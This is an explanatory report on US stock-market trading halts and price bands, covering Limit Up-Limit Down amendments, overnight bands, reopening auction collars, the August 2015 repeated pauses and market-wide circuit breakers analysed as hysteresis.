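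The committee's counts only partly support its view that straddle states are of little concern because they merely reflect wide gaps between buy and sell prices, mostly at the open. In 2025, a third of straddle states came in the first 15 minutes, a high rate for such a short period, but 59% came in the long middle of the day.

The committee concluded that the bands need no further calibration because the pattern of events changed little from 2024 to 2025, apart from the overall increase. That comparison is a reasonable check for sudden faults, but a stable pattern would look the same whether the bands were well placed or had been slightly too tight for years. To tell the difference, one would need to know where prices went after each limit state and pause.

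### A bad reference price at the open

Single stocks pause so often that researchers can see what happens when the exchanges change one part of the rule, as they did in 2016 with Amendment 10.

The change concerned the first reference price of the day. When a stock trades in the opening auction, the auction price becomes the reference price. Many small stocks and funds open without a trade, and the plan originally used the midpoint between their best buy and sell orders. Early in the morning that midpoint could be almost meaningless. Suppose a Tier 2 fund closed yesterday at $20, and the only orders this morning are to buy at $11 and sell at $21. The midpoint is $16, which gives bands of $14.40 and $17.60. A buyer willing to pay yesterday's price of $20 can bid no more than $17.60, which no seller will accept. The fund enters a limit state and, 15 seconds later, a pause, even though its value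 hasn't changed.

Amendment 10 replaced the midpoint with the previous day's closing price. In the example, the bands become $18 and $22, and the buyer at $20 can trade normally once a seller agrees. Hughes, an SEC staff member, found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that trading pauses became more than 75% less frequent after the change.

The amendment seems to explain the decline in pauses better than a calmer market would, because the decline was largest in Tier 2 and in the first 30 minutes of the day, where bad midpoints were most likely. This suggests that most of the earlier pauses came from measuring moves against the wrong price. The exchanges removed these pauses without widening the bands or lengthening the 15-second wait, so stocks lost no protection against real crashes later in the day.

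### Hong Kong's band without a pause

Hong Kong's exchange responds to a sudden price move without stopping trading. Its volatility control mechanism, introduced for stocks in 2016, compares each potential trade with the last price from five minutes earlier. The permitted difference is 10% for the largest companies, 15% for medium-sized ones and 20% for small ones. If an order would trade beyond that limit, the exchange rejects it and starts a five-minute cooling-off period, during which trading continues within a fixed band of the same width around the same reference price. Normal trading then resumes without an auction.

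If a large company's shares traded at HK$100 five minutes ago and an order would now trade at HK$89, the exchange blocks the trade. For the next five minutes, people can buy and sell only between HK$90 and HK$110. Someone who needs cash can still sell if a buyer will pay at least HK$90.

The Hong Kong rule is less disruptive when the price move was a mistake, because everyone can keep trading. It is less helpful when the shares are really worth HK$80. Buyers then have no reason to pay HK$90, so trading may stop for five minutes even though the market is formally open. There is also no auction at the end to gather the waiting orders. The US rule stops trading completely so that the exchange can hold such an auction.

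### Overnight bands since December 2026

US exchanges recently had to decide what to do when an auction is impractical. Several planned to open from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., when few people trade US stocks. Overnight trading on existing private venues made up only 0.8% of all trading in April to June 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). In May the exchanges proposed temporary price bands for these hours as Amendment 27 to the plan. The SEC received no comments and approved the amendment on 5 August (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026).

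The overnight bands stay fixed. Each stock has two reference prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade before 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If a stock closes at $50 and disappointing results then bring the second reference price down to $44, its bands are $35.20 and $60. The exchanges added the second price because companies often publish news after 4 p.m., and bands around an outdated close would be too tight on one side.

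Each band must also be at least $3 from its reference price, or $1 for stocks that closed below $1. For a $10 stock, this widens the band from $2 to $3 on each side. For a stock at $3 or less, the lower band falls to zero or below, so the rule sets no floor.

| | Daytime | Overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Reference price | Average of the last five minutes | Close and last trade before 7:45 p.m. |
| Usual width for a large company | 5%, or 10% near the close | 20% |
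| Bands move with the market | Yes | No |
| Automatic pause at a band | After 15 seconds | None |
| Restart after a halt | Auction, after at least five minutes | Not before 4 a.m. |

When a stock reaches an overnight band, exchanges refuse trades beyond it but do not pause trading. The stock's main exchange can choose to halt trading, for example when orders keep arriving outside the bands, but the stock then stays closed until the overnight session ends. The exchanges expect too few traders at night for a reopening auction to work, and they prefer a long halt to a restart at an unreliable price. The session ends at 4 a.m., so such a halt can last at most seven hours. Trading then continues without bands until 9:30 a.m. so that prices can respond freely to the company news that often comes out before the regular opening.

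Fixed bands have a drawback when news arrives overnight. Suppose a stock closed at $50 and news at 10 p.m. cuts its value to $25. The lower band stays at $40, so the stock cannot trade near its new value for six hours, and a careless buyer might still pay $40. Clancy (2026), in *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*, reported that participants at a roundtable feared the limits could leave stocks trading at unrealistic values.

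The exchanges accept that the bands may hold back some justified price moves, but they expect this to be rare. They studied trading on Blue Ocean, a private overnight venue, and found that about one stock or fund a day would come close to the bands. Blue Ocean already rejects orders more than 20% from its own reference price, so the exchanges counted trades that reached 18% instead. This count leaves out the rejected orders, which are the most relevant. The market is also small, and behaviour may change as more people trade at night.

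Reuters' *US stocks begin 23-hour trading in new era for Wall Street* (2026) reported that the first overnight session on the public exchanges opened on schedule on the evening of 6 December, New York time. The plan text gives the same date for the expected start of the bands. The exchanges intend to study the results in 2027 and replace the temporary rule by the end of that year. They expect the new version to let a band move when orders stay at its edge, and perhaps to start from a narrower percentage.

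## How trading restarts: reopening auctions

A trading pause or a market-wide halt normally ends with a reopening auction on the stock's main exchange, after which continuous trading resumes. If the auction price would fall outside a permitted range, or some orders without a price limit would go unfilled, most exchanges postpone the auction, usually by five minutes.

### From orders to a price

The auction starts with orders already in the book. During a market-wide halt, for example, NYSE cancels hidden orders in the stocks it lists but keeps unfilled market orders, which accept whatever price is available. Traders can also enter new orders and change or cancel old ones. For stocks listed elsewhere, NYSE sends new market orders to the listing exchange and rejects most other new orders, so that orders collect in one place.

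As orders arrive, the exchange keeps recalculating the indicative price, at which the most shares would trade if the auction took place now. It also publishes the imbalance, the number of shares that would be left unfilled on one side at that price. Nasdaq publishes imbalance data for the full 15 minutes of a market-wide halt, according to its *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions*. It uses the same auction to start trading in newly listed companies, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes updates every second before those auctions.

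The stock in the earlier example paused at 11:02:25 after falling to its lower band of $47.50. Suppose that by 11:07:25 its main exchange has these orders:

| Buy orders | Sell orders |
|---|---|
| 500 shares at any price | 1,500 shares at any price |
| 700 shares at up to $47.50 | 1,000 shares at $45.00 or more |
| 1,800 shares at up to $46.00 | 1,000 shares at $46.00 or more |
| 2,000 shares at up to $45.00 | 800 shares at $47.50 or more |

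At each possible price, these orders add up as follows:

| Auction price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that trade | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45.00 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 to buy |
| $46.00 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 3,000 | 500 to sell |
| $47.50 | 1,200 | 4,300 | 1,200 | 3,100 to sell |

$46.00 matches more shares than any other price, so it is the auction price. All the market orders trade. The sellers who asked for at least $46.00 sell only half of their 1,000 shares.

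Other traders can see from the published imbalance of 500 shares that they could still buy at about $46.00. On NYSE Arca and NYSE American, two exchanges in the NYSE group, they can use an imbalance-only order. Such an order to buy trades only if sellers have shares left over at the auction price, so it can shrink the imbalance but never add to it. NYSE American set out this order type and its other reopening rules, copied from NYSE Arca, in a Federal Register notice (2017).

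Both exchanges also restrict orders in the last five seconds before a scheduled auction. They reject new auction-only orders that would enlarge or reverse the imbalance, and use other late orders only to offset the remaining imbalance. This gives the imbalance time to stabilize, so a large order in the final second cannot overturn the result.

### Collars and extensions

The price that matches the most shares can be a bad one if there are few orders. If every buyer in the example had cancelled except one with a placeholder order at one cent, the sellers with market orders would have sold at one cent. An auction collar prevents this by limiting the range of prices at which the auction may take place.

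When a single stock pauses at its lower band, the collar for the reopening auction runs from 5% below that band up to the old upper band. In the example, 5% of $47.50 is about $2.38, so the auction price can be anywhere from $45.12 to $52.50, and $46.00 is allowed. When a stock pauses at its upper band, the collar runs from the old lower band up to 5% above the upper one. If the band at which the stock paused is $3 or less, the exchange uses 15 cents instead of 5%, because 5% of such a low price would leave too little room.

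At the scheduled time, the exchange postpones the auction if either of these conditions holds:

- the price that matches the most shares, calculated as if there were no collar, lies outside the collar;
- some market orders would remain unfilled.

The first extension lasts a full five minutes, even if the orders balance sooner. Each later extension also lasts up to five minutes, but the exchange holds the auction as soon as neither condition holds. At the start of every extension, it widens the collar on the side of the pressure. With *B* for the lower band at which the stock paused, the lower end of the collar after *n* extensions is:

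- lower end = *B* × (0.95 − 0.05*n*)

Suppose another stock has a reference price of $40.00 and bands of $38.00 and $42.00. After very bad news, trading pauses at the lower band at 10:00:00. Each step is 5% of $38.00, or $1.90.

| Time | Collar | Price that matches the most shares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05:00 | $36.10 to $42.00 | $31.00 | First extension |
| 10:10:00 | $34.20 to $42.00 | $31.80 | Second extension |
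| 10:12:20 | $32.30 to $42.00 | $32.60 | Auction at $32.60 |

At 10:05 the price is far below the collar, so the exchange extends the halt to 10:10. A few buyers arrive and raise the indicative price to $31.80, which is still too low. The exchange extends the halt a second time and immediately widens the collar to $32.30. At 10:12:20 more buyers bring the price inside the collar, and the auction takes place at once. The stock has been closed for 12 minutes and 20 seconds and reopens 18.5% below its old reference price.

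The collar therefore slows a fall but does not stop it. If the news had cut the stock's value to $20, the lower end would have reached $20.90 at 10:40 and $19.00 at 10:45, so the stock could have reopened 45 minutes after the pause. By 11:35 the lower end would be zero, so the collar would no longer rule out any low price. Unfilled market orders can still delay the auction after that. If many people want to sell at any price and too few want to buy, the exchange keeps extending the pause until the closing auction.

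NYSE American argued that the exact size of the steps matters less because the collar keeps widening. Step size does matter less for whether the stock can reopen, but it still affects how long reopening takes. With steps of 10%, the stock worth $20 could have reopened after 20 minutes instead of 45.

After a sharp fall, the exchange leaves the upper end of the collar at the old upper price band because prices often bounce back. If buyers rush in during the pause, the stock can't immediately reopen above that band. If buyers still want to pay more at the next reopening attempt, the exchange raises the upper end for that extension and leaves the lower end unchanged.

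Members of NYSE American can also no longer ask the exchange to cancel a trade made in these auctions as clearly erroneous. Cancellations after the flash crash meant that someone who bought at a low price during the panic could lose the purchase. The exchange reasoned that a price reached through gradual, public widening is unlikely to be a mistake.

The New York Stock Exchange itself relies more on people. For each stock it lists, a firm called a designated market maker runs the auction electronically or by hand. The firm chooses a price that fills every buy order that allows a higher price and every sell order that allows a lower one.

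### Wider collars after company news

Until 2025 Nasdaq had no collars for reopening a stock after a halt for company news or similar reasons. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Order Granting Approval* (2025) introduced them for several kinds of halt. Company news accounted for 98% of such halts in 2023.

Nasdaq collects orders for five minutes and first allows a price up to 10% above or below its last trade in the stock. If the auction can't take place within that range, Nasdaq widens the range by another 10% on each side for the next five minutes, and then by 20% on each side for every further period. Each step must be at least $1, or $0.50 for stocks priced at $1 or less.

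The order gives an example of a stock that last traded at $100 before a halt at 1:30 p.m. At 1:35 its collar is $90–$110, but buy and sell orders match at $122. Nasdaq widens the collar to $80–$120 and waits until 1:40. The orders still match at $122, so Nasdaq widens the collar to $60–$140, and the auction takes place at 1:40:01. If the collar had widened in steps of 5%, its upper end would not have passed $122 until 1:50.

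| | After a single-stock pause | After a market-wide halt | After a news halt on Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wait before the auction | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes of collecting orders |
| Starting point | The band at which the stock paused | The last trade | The last trade on Nasdaq |
| First collar | 5% beyond that band, and the opposite band | 5% on each side | 10% on each side |
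| Each extension adds | 5% on the side of the pressure | 5% on the side of the pressure | 10%, then 20% each time, on both sides |

Nasdaq chose wider steps because news such as a drug trial result can justify a large price change, which narrow steps would only delay. It widens both ends of the price range because, when the halt begins, nobody knows whether the news will bring in buyers or sellers. After a single-stock pause, traders can already tell the direction from the band that the stock reached.

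After a news halt, Nasdaq's staff had avoided scheduling a restart later than 3:30 p.m. so that it would not interfere with the closing auction. But repeated extensions can now push a 3:30 restart past 3:50. Nasdaq therefore skips the reopening auction if a stock is still halted at 3:50 and the exchange has already started collecting orders for its reopening. It includes those orders in a special closing auction at 4:00.

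NYSE Arca and NYSE American also skip late reopenings, and their closing auction uses the most recently widened collar. Under the usual closing collar, which is 10% or $0.50 on either side, whichever is wider, a stock in the middle of a large fall might be unable to close at a realistic price.

### The repeated pauses of 24 August 2015

The 5% steps date from 2017. The earlier reopening rules had failed on Monday 24 August 2015, when a fall in Asian markets spread to the United States. The SPY fund opened 5.2% below Friday's close. By 9:35 a.m. it was down 7.8%, and by 9:40 it had recovered past its opening price.

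Exchanges paused single stocks and funds 1,278 times during the day, according to an SEC staff research note reported in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products were funds that hold a basket of securities and trade like a stock. The other 220 pauses were in ordinary stocks and other securities. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no pauses.

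*The ETF Stress Test of August 24, 2015*, a comment letter to the SEC, lists the trading halts in SPLV, a fund that held 100 of the less volatile stocks in the S&P 500. Trading stopped at 9:30:35 and resumed at 9:36:00, stopped again at 9:36:15, resumed at 9:42:00 and stopped at 9:42:15. This continued until 10:36, by which time the fund had paused 11 times. In the 65 minutes after the first pause, it traded for about three minutes in total. Its price fell as much as 46% below Friday's close, while the index it followed fell about 4%. The index probably understated the fall in its stocks because many had not opened yet, but the gap is far too large for this to explain.

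Part of the trouble was that market makers, who normally buy a fund when it becomes cheaper than the stocks it holds, could not tell what the funds were worth. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 stocks it lists, according to the research note's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Late openings can't fully explain the swings, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also swung widely even though every Nasdaq-listed stock had opened on time.

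*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) compares funds that paused with funds that didn't. The quarter of funds with the largest jump in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The quarter with the largest drop in available orders were five times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. A fund's size and usual trading volume did not predict pauses. These correlations come from one morning, but they are consistent with many people selling when few buy orders were available.

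The late openings also affected the market-wide rule. For stocks that had not opened on their main exchange, the published S&P 500 still used Friday's closing prices, so the index showed a fall of only 5.2%. At current prices, the stocks in SPY were down 8%. An index based on those prices would have crossed the 7% trigger and halted the whole market. The published index was therefore out of date that morning even without many pauses in its stocks.

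SPLV often paused again 15 seconds after reopening. A limit state has to last 15 seconds before it causes a pause, so the fund must have been at a price band almost from the moment trading resumed. Heavy selling can explain a single pause but not these immediate repeats, which suggest that the reopening price was bad.

NYSE Arca, which handled SPLV's halts, kept the reopening price of some securities within 1% of the last trade before the pause. Small, Browne, Pollackov and colleagues (2016) argued in *SEC Action to Address Market Structure Issues Related to August 24, 2015* that this limit produced unrealistic prices and repeated halts. The 18 signatories came from fund managers, brokers, trading firms and research firms.

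As a simplified example, suppose a fund is worth $35, but panic selling has pushed its price to $25 before a pause. Buyers are ready to pay $35, but the auction price can't exceed $25.25. Trading resumes with an upper band 5% above that, at $26.51. Buyers immediately bid at that limit, and after 15 seconds trading pauses again. The next auction can add 1% and the next band another 5%, so each round raises the price by about 6%. Getting back to $35 takes six rounds, or about half an hour. Meanwhile, anyone who sells during the short bursts of trading gets far less than the fund is worth.

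### Amendment 12

The exchanges filed their fix in September 2016 as the twelfth amendment to the Limit Up-Limit Down plan, and the SEC approved it in January 2017. The amendment determines who may restart trading and when. Most of the new rules on collars and extensions came in separate filings by the exchanges.

Previously, if the main exchange had not reopened a stock within ten minutes, other exchanges could start trading it. Under the amendment, the pause continues until the main exchange reopens the stock, however long that takes. Exchanges also may not resume trading without price bands. NYSE's *Amendment 12 Overview* describes an earlier gap in this protection that let a stock trade briefly after an auction before its new bands arrived. The NYSE group's exchanges closed that gap in 2016.

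Other exchanges can still restart first, after at least ten minutes, if a technical fault stops the main exchange. The new price bands are then calculated from the band price at which the stock paused. According to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment*, the exchanges chose that price because it should be closer to the latest trading, which should help to prevent another pause. Other exchanges can no longer restart first because of a shortage of buyers. Under the old version, they could restart after ten minutes whether the main exchange had broken down or was still waiting for orders to balance.

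The drawback is that a pause no longer has a practical maximum of ten minutes, so a seller may have to wait much longer, and the main exchange controls the restart. In return, the orders stay together in one auction, and each extension widens the collar, which makes the auction easier to hold.

Under the new procedure, the fund in the example might not get back to $35 any sooner, but it would go through one long pause and one auction at a realistic price instead of repeatedly restarting at bad prices. Suppose the fund paused at a lower band of $25, with an upper band of $27.63. Each extension now adds $1.25 to the upper end of the collar, which passes $35 after 30 minutes, about as long as before.

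*The ETF Stress Test of August 24, 2015* had suggested that a security that halts several times might stay closed until regulators had found the cause and tried to fix it. This stricter remedy would also have stopped the repeated restarts, but an investigation has no natural deadline. The exchanges instead chose conditions that a computer can check.

The SEC noted that the exchanges expected Amendment 12 to reduce repeated pauses. A later drop would be weak evidence that Amendment 12 caused it, because Amendment 10 had already removed many pauses the year before.

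### The sequence after a market-wide halt

When the whole market has stopped, every stock needs a new price at about the same time. Since 12 October 2020, US markets have restarted in stages:

| Time after the trigger | What restarts |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Futures on the main US stock indices |
| 15 minutes at the earliest | Reopening auctions on each stock's main exchange |
| After a stock's auction | Trading in that stock on other exchanges, once they have its price bands, and in options on it |

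The futures restart early because a task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms recommended it to the Chicago Mercantile Exchange after the halts of March 2020. The MWCB Working Group lists the contracts covered, which track the S&P 500, the Nasdaq-100, the Dow and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies. If the current timetable had applied to the halt of 12 March 2020, futures would have resumed at 9:45:44 a.m., five minutes before the first stock auctions.

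Traders see the futures price while they can still change their auction orders. Suppose S&P 500 futures resume 3% below their last price before the halt. A market maker can then lower its bids for many stocks by a similar amount, adjusting for how closely each stock follows the market. Without the futures, it would have to guess how far the market had moved from orders that other traders can still cancel.

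The early restart might also push the futures price too low. For five minutes, someone who wants to sell US stocks quickly can do so only through futures, so selling could concentrate there. We can't tell from the March 2020 halts which effect is larger, because they happened before the change.

A stock may stay closed after the 15-minute minimum ends. After each halt, NYSE announces when its stocks will begin to reopen. On Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and NYSE American, a stock whose price falls outside the collar waits at least another five minutes. A stock already halted for company news stays closed until that halt also ends.

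If a market-wide halt begins late in the day, a stock may not get a reopening auction. Suppose the S&P 500 reaches the 7% trigger at 3:24 p.m. The first auctions can take place at 3:39. If a stock on NYSE Arca needs more time, its auction can be extended to 3:44 and then to 3:49. If its orders still do not balance by 3:50, the exchange stops trying to reopen it, and the stock stays halted until the closing auction at 4:00.

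After a Level 3 halt, NYSE and Nasdaq reopen the next morning with their normal opening procedures, and early trading begins at 4 a.m. as usual.

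## Which parts of the rules create hysteresis

US trading-halt rules produce hysteresis in the broad sense that includes timers, because whether the market is open depends on what happened earlier in the day as well as on the current index level. No US rule requires prices to recover before trading resumes, so a halt has no equivalent of the second temperature at which a thermostat switches back.

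### The market-wide halt as a state machine

A state machine describes a system as a short list of states and the events that move it from one state to another. Under the market-wide rule, a stock can be open, halted, in auction or closed for the day. The exchanges must also keep track of which levels have already fired that day. Leaving out single-stock pauses and news halts, the transitions are:

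| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Index is down 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m., and that level has not fired today | Halted |
| Open | Index is down 20% | Closed for the day |
| Open | Normal close at 4 p.m. | Closed for the day |
| Halted | Fewer than 15 minutes have passed | Halted |
| Halted | 15 minutes have passed | In auction |
| In auction | Orders match at a permitted price | Open |
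| In auction | Orders do not match at a permitted price | In auction, usually with a wider price range |
| In auction | It is 3:50 p.m. | No trading until the closing auction, then closed for the day |
| Closed for the day | The next trading day begins | Open, with every level re-armed |

A fall in the index can halt trading, but the restart depends on the clock and on the orders in each stock's auction, not on the index.

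The index could barely move during a halt anyway, because its stocks have stopped trading. Brokers can't supply new prices by trading among themselves off the exchanges either, because FINRA's *6121. Trading Halts Due to Extraordinary Market Volatility*, a rule of the body that oversees US brokers, extends the halt to those trades.

An exchange could still estimate the index from futures, which resume after ten minutes, or from the indicative prices in the auctions. It could then wait for that estimate to recover before reopening, but this would defeat the exchanges' stated aim of letting prices adjust.

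### Where the memory lies

Whether the market is open, and whether a further fall would halt it, depends on when the last halt began and which trigger levels have already fired, as well as on the index value. Suppose it is 11 a.m. and the last index value was 8% below the previous close. If the index reached the 7% trigger five minutes ago, trading has stopped. If it reached the trigger at 10 a.m., trading has probably resumed. Similarly, if the index is down 6% and the market is open, whether a further fall to 7% would cause a halt depends on whether that level has already fired.

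The minimum halt time keeps the market closed for 15 minutes even if the reason for the halt disappears after one minute. Each level can also halt trading only once a day, which affects what happens after the market reopens. Under Dennis Bernstein's strict test, which checks whether an effect remains as the input changes ever more slowly, only the once-a-day limit is hysteresis. If each move in the index took hours, a 15-minute delay would hardly matter, but a second fall to 7%, the Level 1 threshold, would still not stop trading. This effect lasts until the levels reset the next morning.

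The market-wide rule sets a minimum time closed but no minimum time open, whereas refrigerator timers often set a minimum time both on and off. Trading could therefore resume and stop again a minute later if the index dropped straight to the next level. The gap between the levels makes this less likely, because an index that reopens 7% down has to lose another 6.5% of its value to be 13% down.

On 27 October 1997, the gap between the triggers was only about 2.6% of the previous close, and the Dow crossed it in 24 minutes. At the same speed, crossing today's gap would take about 55 minutes. The MWCB Working Group reports that some in the industry think the closeness of the 1997 triggers may have added to the selling after the first halt.

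The reopening auction adds a different condition. A fall in the index is enough to stop trading in every stock, but each stock needs a workable balance of orders before it can restart. Trading is therefore easier to stop than to restart, even though restarting doesn't require any particular price.

It also means that the halt has no fixed maximum length. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022) notes in a footnote that the rules halt trading for 15 minutes but set no time by which it must resume. The exchanges' 2011 proposal, published in the Federal Register, included a fallback that let other exchanges start trading a stock if its main exchange had not reopened it within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The fallback now has little effect, because most or all other exchanges wait for price bands and therefore for the main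 exchange's auction.

The lack of a reopening deadline caused no trouble in March 2020, when every security reopened within 30 minutes of the end of each halt. The widening auction collars and the closing auction are now the main safeguards against a long closure.

### Four rules on the same afternoon

To see what each part of the rules contributes, suppose the S&P 500 has been down 6.5% all morning. At 1:00 p.m. it falls to 7.2% down for five minutes, rises to 6.8% down for five minutes, and keeps alternating between the two levels until 3:00. It then stays at 6.5% down until the close at 4:00.

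Now compare four rules:

- **One threshold:** the market is closed whenever the index is down 7% or more, and open otherwise.
- **Two thresholds:** the market closes when the index is down 7% and reopens when it is down only 5%.
- **Timer alone:** the market closes for 15 minutes when the index is down 7%, and the trigger re-arms as soon as trading resumes.
- **Actual rule:** the market closes for at least 15 minutes when the index is down 7%, and the next trigger that day is 13%.

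The first two rules need an index value while the market is closed. To compare the rules fairly, we assume that everyone can see the true value throughout, perhaps from futures that never stop trading. We also assume that every auction succeeds immediately and that the three invented rules have no afternoon cut-off.

Under the single threshold, the market closes at 1:00, reopens at 1:05, closes again at 1:10, and so on, for a total of 12 halts. Hysteresis should prevent this whipsaw. With two thresholds, the market closes at 1:00 and stays closed for the rest of the day because the index never recovers to 5% down.

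With the timer alone, the market reopens at 1:15, when the index is down 6.8%. Five minutes later the index drops below the trigger again, starting another 15-minute halt. The market halts six times between 1:00 and 3:00 and is open for only 30 minutes, in five-minute stretches. Under the actual rule, the market halts once and reopens at 1:15. The later dips to 7.2% don't stop trading because Level 1 has already fired.

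A second path tests the same rules against a lasting fall. The index drops to a 10% loss at 1:00 and stays there until the close.

| Rule | Halts, index alternating | Minutes closed | Halts, index stays 10% down | Minutes closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 12 | 60 | 1 | 180 |
| Two thresholds | 1 | 180 | 1 | 180 |
| Timer alone | 6 | 90 | 12 | About 180 |
| Actual rule | 1 | 15 | 1 | 15 |

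In the lasting fall, the timer alone does almost as badly as the thresholds. Each time trading resumes, the next index reading is still below the 7% threshold and starts another halt, so the market opens for about a second every quarter of an hour. A minimum halt time prevents very short halts, but it can't prevent repeated ones unless the trigger also changes.

The problem with two thresholds could arise in practice. According to the MWCB Working Group, the index closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, about 12% and 5.2% on the four halt days of March 2020. If trading could resume only at 5% down or better, the market might have stayed shut for the rest of each day. On 9 March the index recovered only to 5.5% down after trading resumed, and then fell again. Those prices come from a market that had reopened, so they don't show what investors would have done during a longer closure.

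The comparison counts the drawbacks of closing the market but not the benefits. If another pause at 2:00 p.m. would have helped investors, the actual rule's totals are low partly because it failed to provide one. The example does show that the actual rule limits repeated halts without requiring prices to recover before trading restarts.

### A US rule with two price thresholds

The New York Stock Exchange once used two price thresholds in Rule 80A, which restricted some orders without stopping trading. The rule dated from 1988, the year after the 1987 crash. It limited index arbitrage, in which traders profit from small price differences between index futures and the stocks in the index.

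The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change by the New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (1999) describes the version that had been in force since 1990. When the Dow was 50 points below its previous close, index arbitrage traders could sell S&P 500 stocks only at a price above the last different price, so that their sales would not push prices down further. A matching limit applied to their purchases when the Dow was 50 points up. The restriction ended when the Dow came back to within 25 points of the previous close and could begin again the same day.

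This is the thermostat design. It couldn't leave the market stuck under the restriction, because other traders kept trading as usual, so the Dow could still return to the second threshold.

The rule did switch on and off frequently. According to the exchange's 2007 filing with the SEC, the restriction took effect 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998. There were only 252 trading days in 1998, so it must have taken effect more than once on some of them. The Dow was between about 7,500 and 9,400 that year, so 50 points was roughly 0.6% and the 25-point gap only about 0.3%. The Dow could cross both thresholds several times in an ordinary day.

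In 1999 the exchange changed the thresholds to 2% and 1% of the Dow, converted into points each quarter. The SEC calculated that a 2% trigger would have fired 42 times in 1998. This lower count shows that a second threshold alone is not enough if both are small compared with normal price movements. The change raised the trigger and widened the gap at the same time, so we can't tell from the count how much each contributed.

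The restriction took effect only once in 2004 and 2005 combined, and 15 times in 2007 before the exchange abolished it that autumn. By then the exchange thought the rule did not affect volatility.

### Fixed and moving reference prices

The market-wide rule keeps the same reference price all day, so if the index reopens 7% down after a halt, that 7% still counts toward the next level. Under the Limit Up-Limit Down plan, the reopening auction price normally becomes the stock's new reference price.

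*Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (Jarkowski, 2023), filed for the exchanges, describes how this restart works. For the first five minutes after a normal reopening, the data processor averages only the prices of trades since the pause, including the reopening auction.

A stock can therefore fall in steps through several pauses. Suppose a large company's stock has a reference price of $50. Selling pushes it to the lower band, and after the pause it reopens at the lowest price the first auction collar allows, 5% below the band. This then happens three more times.

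| Pause | Reference price before | Lower band | Auction price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $47.50 | $45.13 |
| 2 | $45.13 | $42.87 | $40.73 |
| 3 | $40.73 | $38.69 | $36.76 |
| 4 | $36.76 | $34.92 | $33.17 |

Each round takes at least 15 seconds at the band and five minutes in the pause. The stock can lose a third of its value in 21 minutes, and its percentage bands are then as wide as they were at the start. The trigger re-arms as soon as the stock reopens, there is no limit on the number of pauses, and no price level ends trading for the day.

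The plan's hysteresis comes largely from the reference price. Two similar stocks that both trade at $46 can have different lower bands. If one has just reopened at that price, its lower band is $43.70. If the other has been falling from a reference price of $48, its lower band is $45.60. The first stock can then drop to $45.50, but the second cannot yet.

A simulation helps show what a moving reference price can control. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) simulates 1,000 traders buying and selling one stock with a constant underlying value of 10,000. For 30,000 time steps, some orders mistakenly became sales at the best available price. Traders who saw the price fall far enough added their own stop-loss sales.

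One version of the market had a price limit, which kept orders within a set distance of the price a certain number of steps earlier. With a limit of 10 per 1,000 steps, the price fell by 298 on average. With a limit of 100 per 10,000 steps, which allows the same speed, it fell by 315. Both results are close to 300, the fall that the permitted speed of 0.01 per step would produce over 30,000 steps. With limits twice as wide, the average falls were 577 and 615. When the limit allowed a faster fall than occurred without any rule, it had little effect, and the price could lose about a fifth of its value.

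The price limit therefore controlled how fast the price fell, while how far it fell also depended on how long the mistaken selling lasted. A circuit breaker with the same settings stopped all orders for a time when the price reached the limit. It did as well as the price limit at 100 per 10,000 steps and better at 10 per 1,000, where the average fall was 152. With the price limit and a short window, unfilled sell orders piled up at successive prices and slowed the recovery. The set-up also favoured the breaker, because the period of mistaken orders kept running while trading was stopped.

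Mizuta and Yagi warn that their finding in favour of the circuit breaker applies only to mistaken orders in individual stocks. In their model the stock is always worth 10,000, so a smaller fall is always better. After real bad news, however, the price should fall.

That difference also helps explain why the two US rules use different reference prices. News can easily halve the value of one company. If a 20% fall closed trading in its stock for the day, the stock could not reach its new price until the next morning. A moving reference price lets it reach that price in stages. The whole market rarely falls that far in a day, and a fixed reference price lets exchanges measure the total fall and respond more strongly as it grows.

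### What the single use gives up

Because a Level 1 halt can happen only once a day, there is no second market-wide halt until the market has fallen 13%. Until then, the price bands on individual stocks still apply, but they only slow trading in each stock separately.

The index entered this range on all four halt days in March 2020. Its lowest points after the halts were 8.01%, 9.58%, 12.18% and 9.83% below the previous close. On 16 March it fell to within one percentage point of Level 2 without triggering a second halt.

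The size of the further fall needed to trigger the next halt depends on how far the market has recovered. If the index reopens at 7% down and stays there, a further fall of 6.5% triggers the next halt. If it first recovers to 3% down, the new fall must be 10.3%, and after a full recovery it must be 13%. After a recovery, an unrelated shock in the afternoon could therefore push prices down much further before trading stopped than it would on a day without an earlier halt.

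The exchanges could reduce this problem by re-arming Level 1 once the index recovered to, say, 3% down. In the alternating example above, the index never gets that high, so there would still be only one halt. After a real recovery, a 7% decline would again trigger a halt. This would bring back a second price threshold, but the market would stay open until the index reached it. If the index never recovered that far, the only consequence would be that Level 1 stayed unavailable, as it does now.

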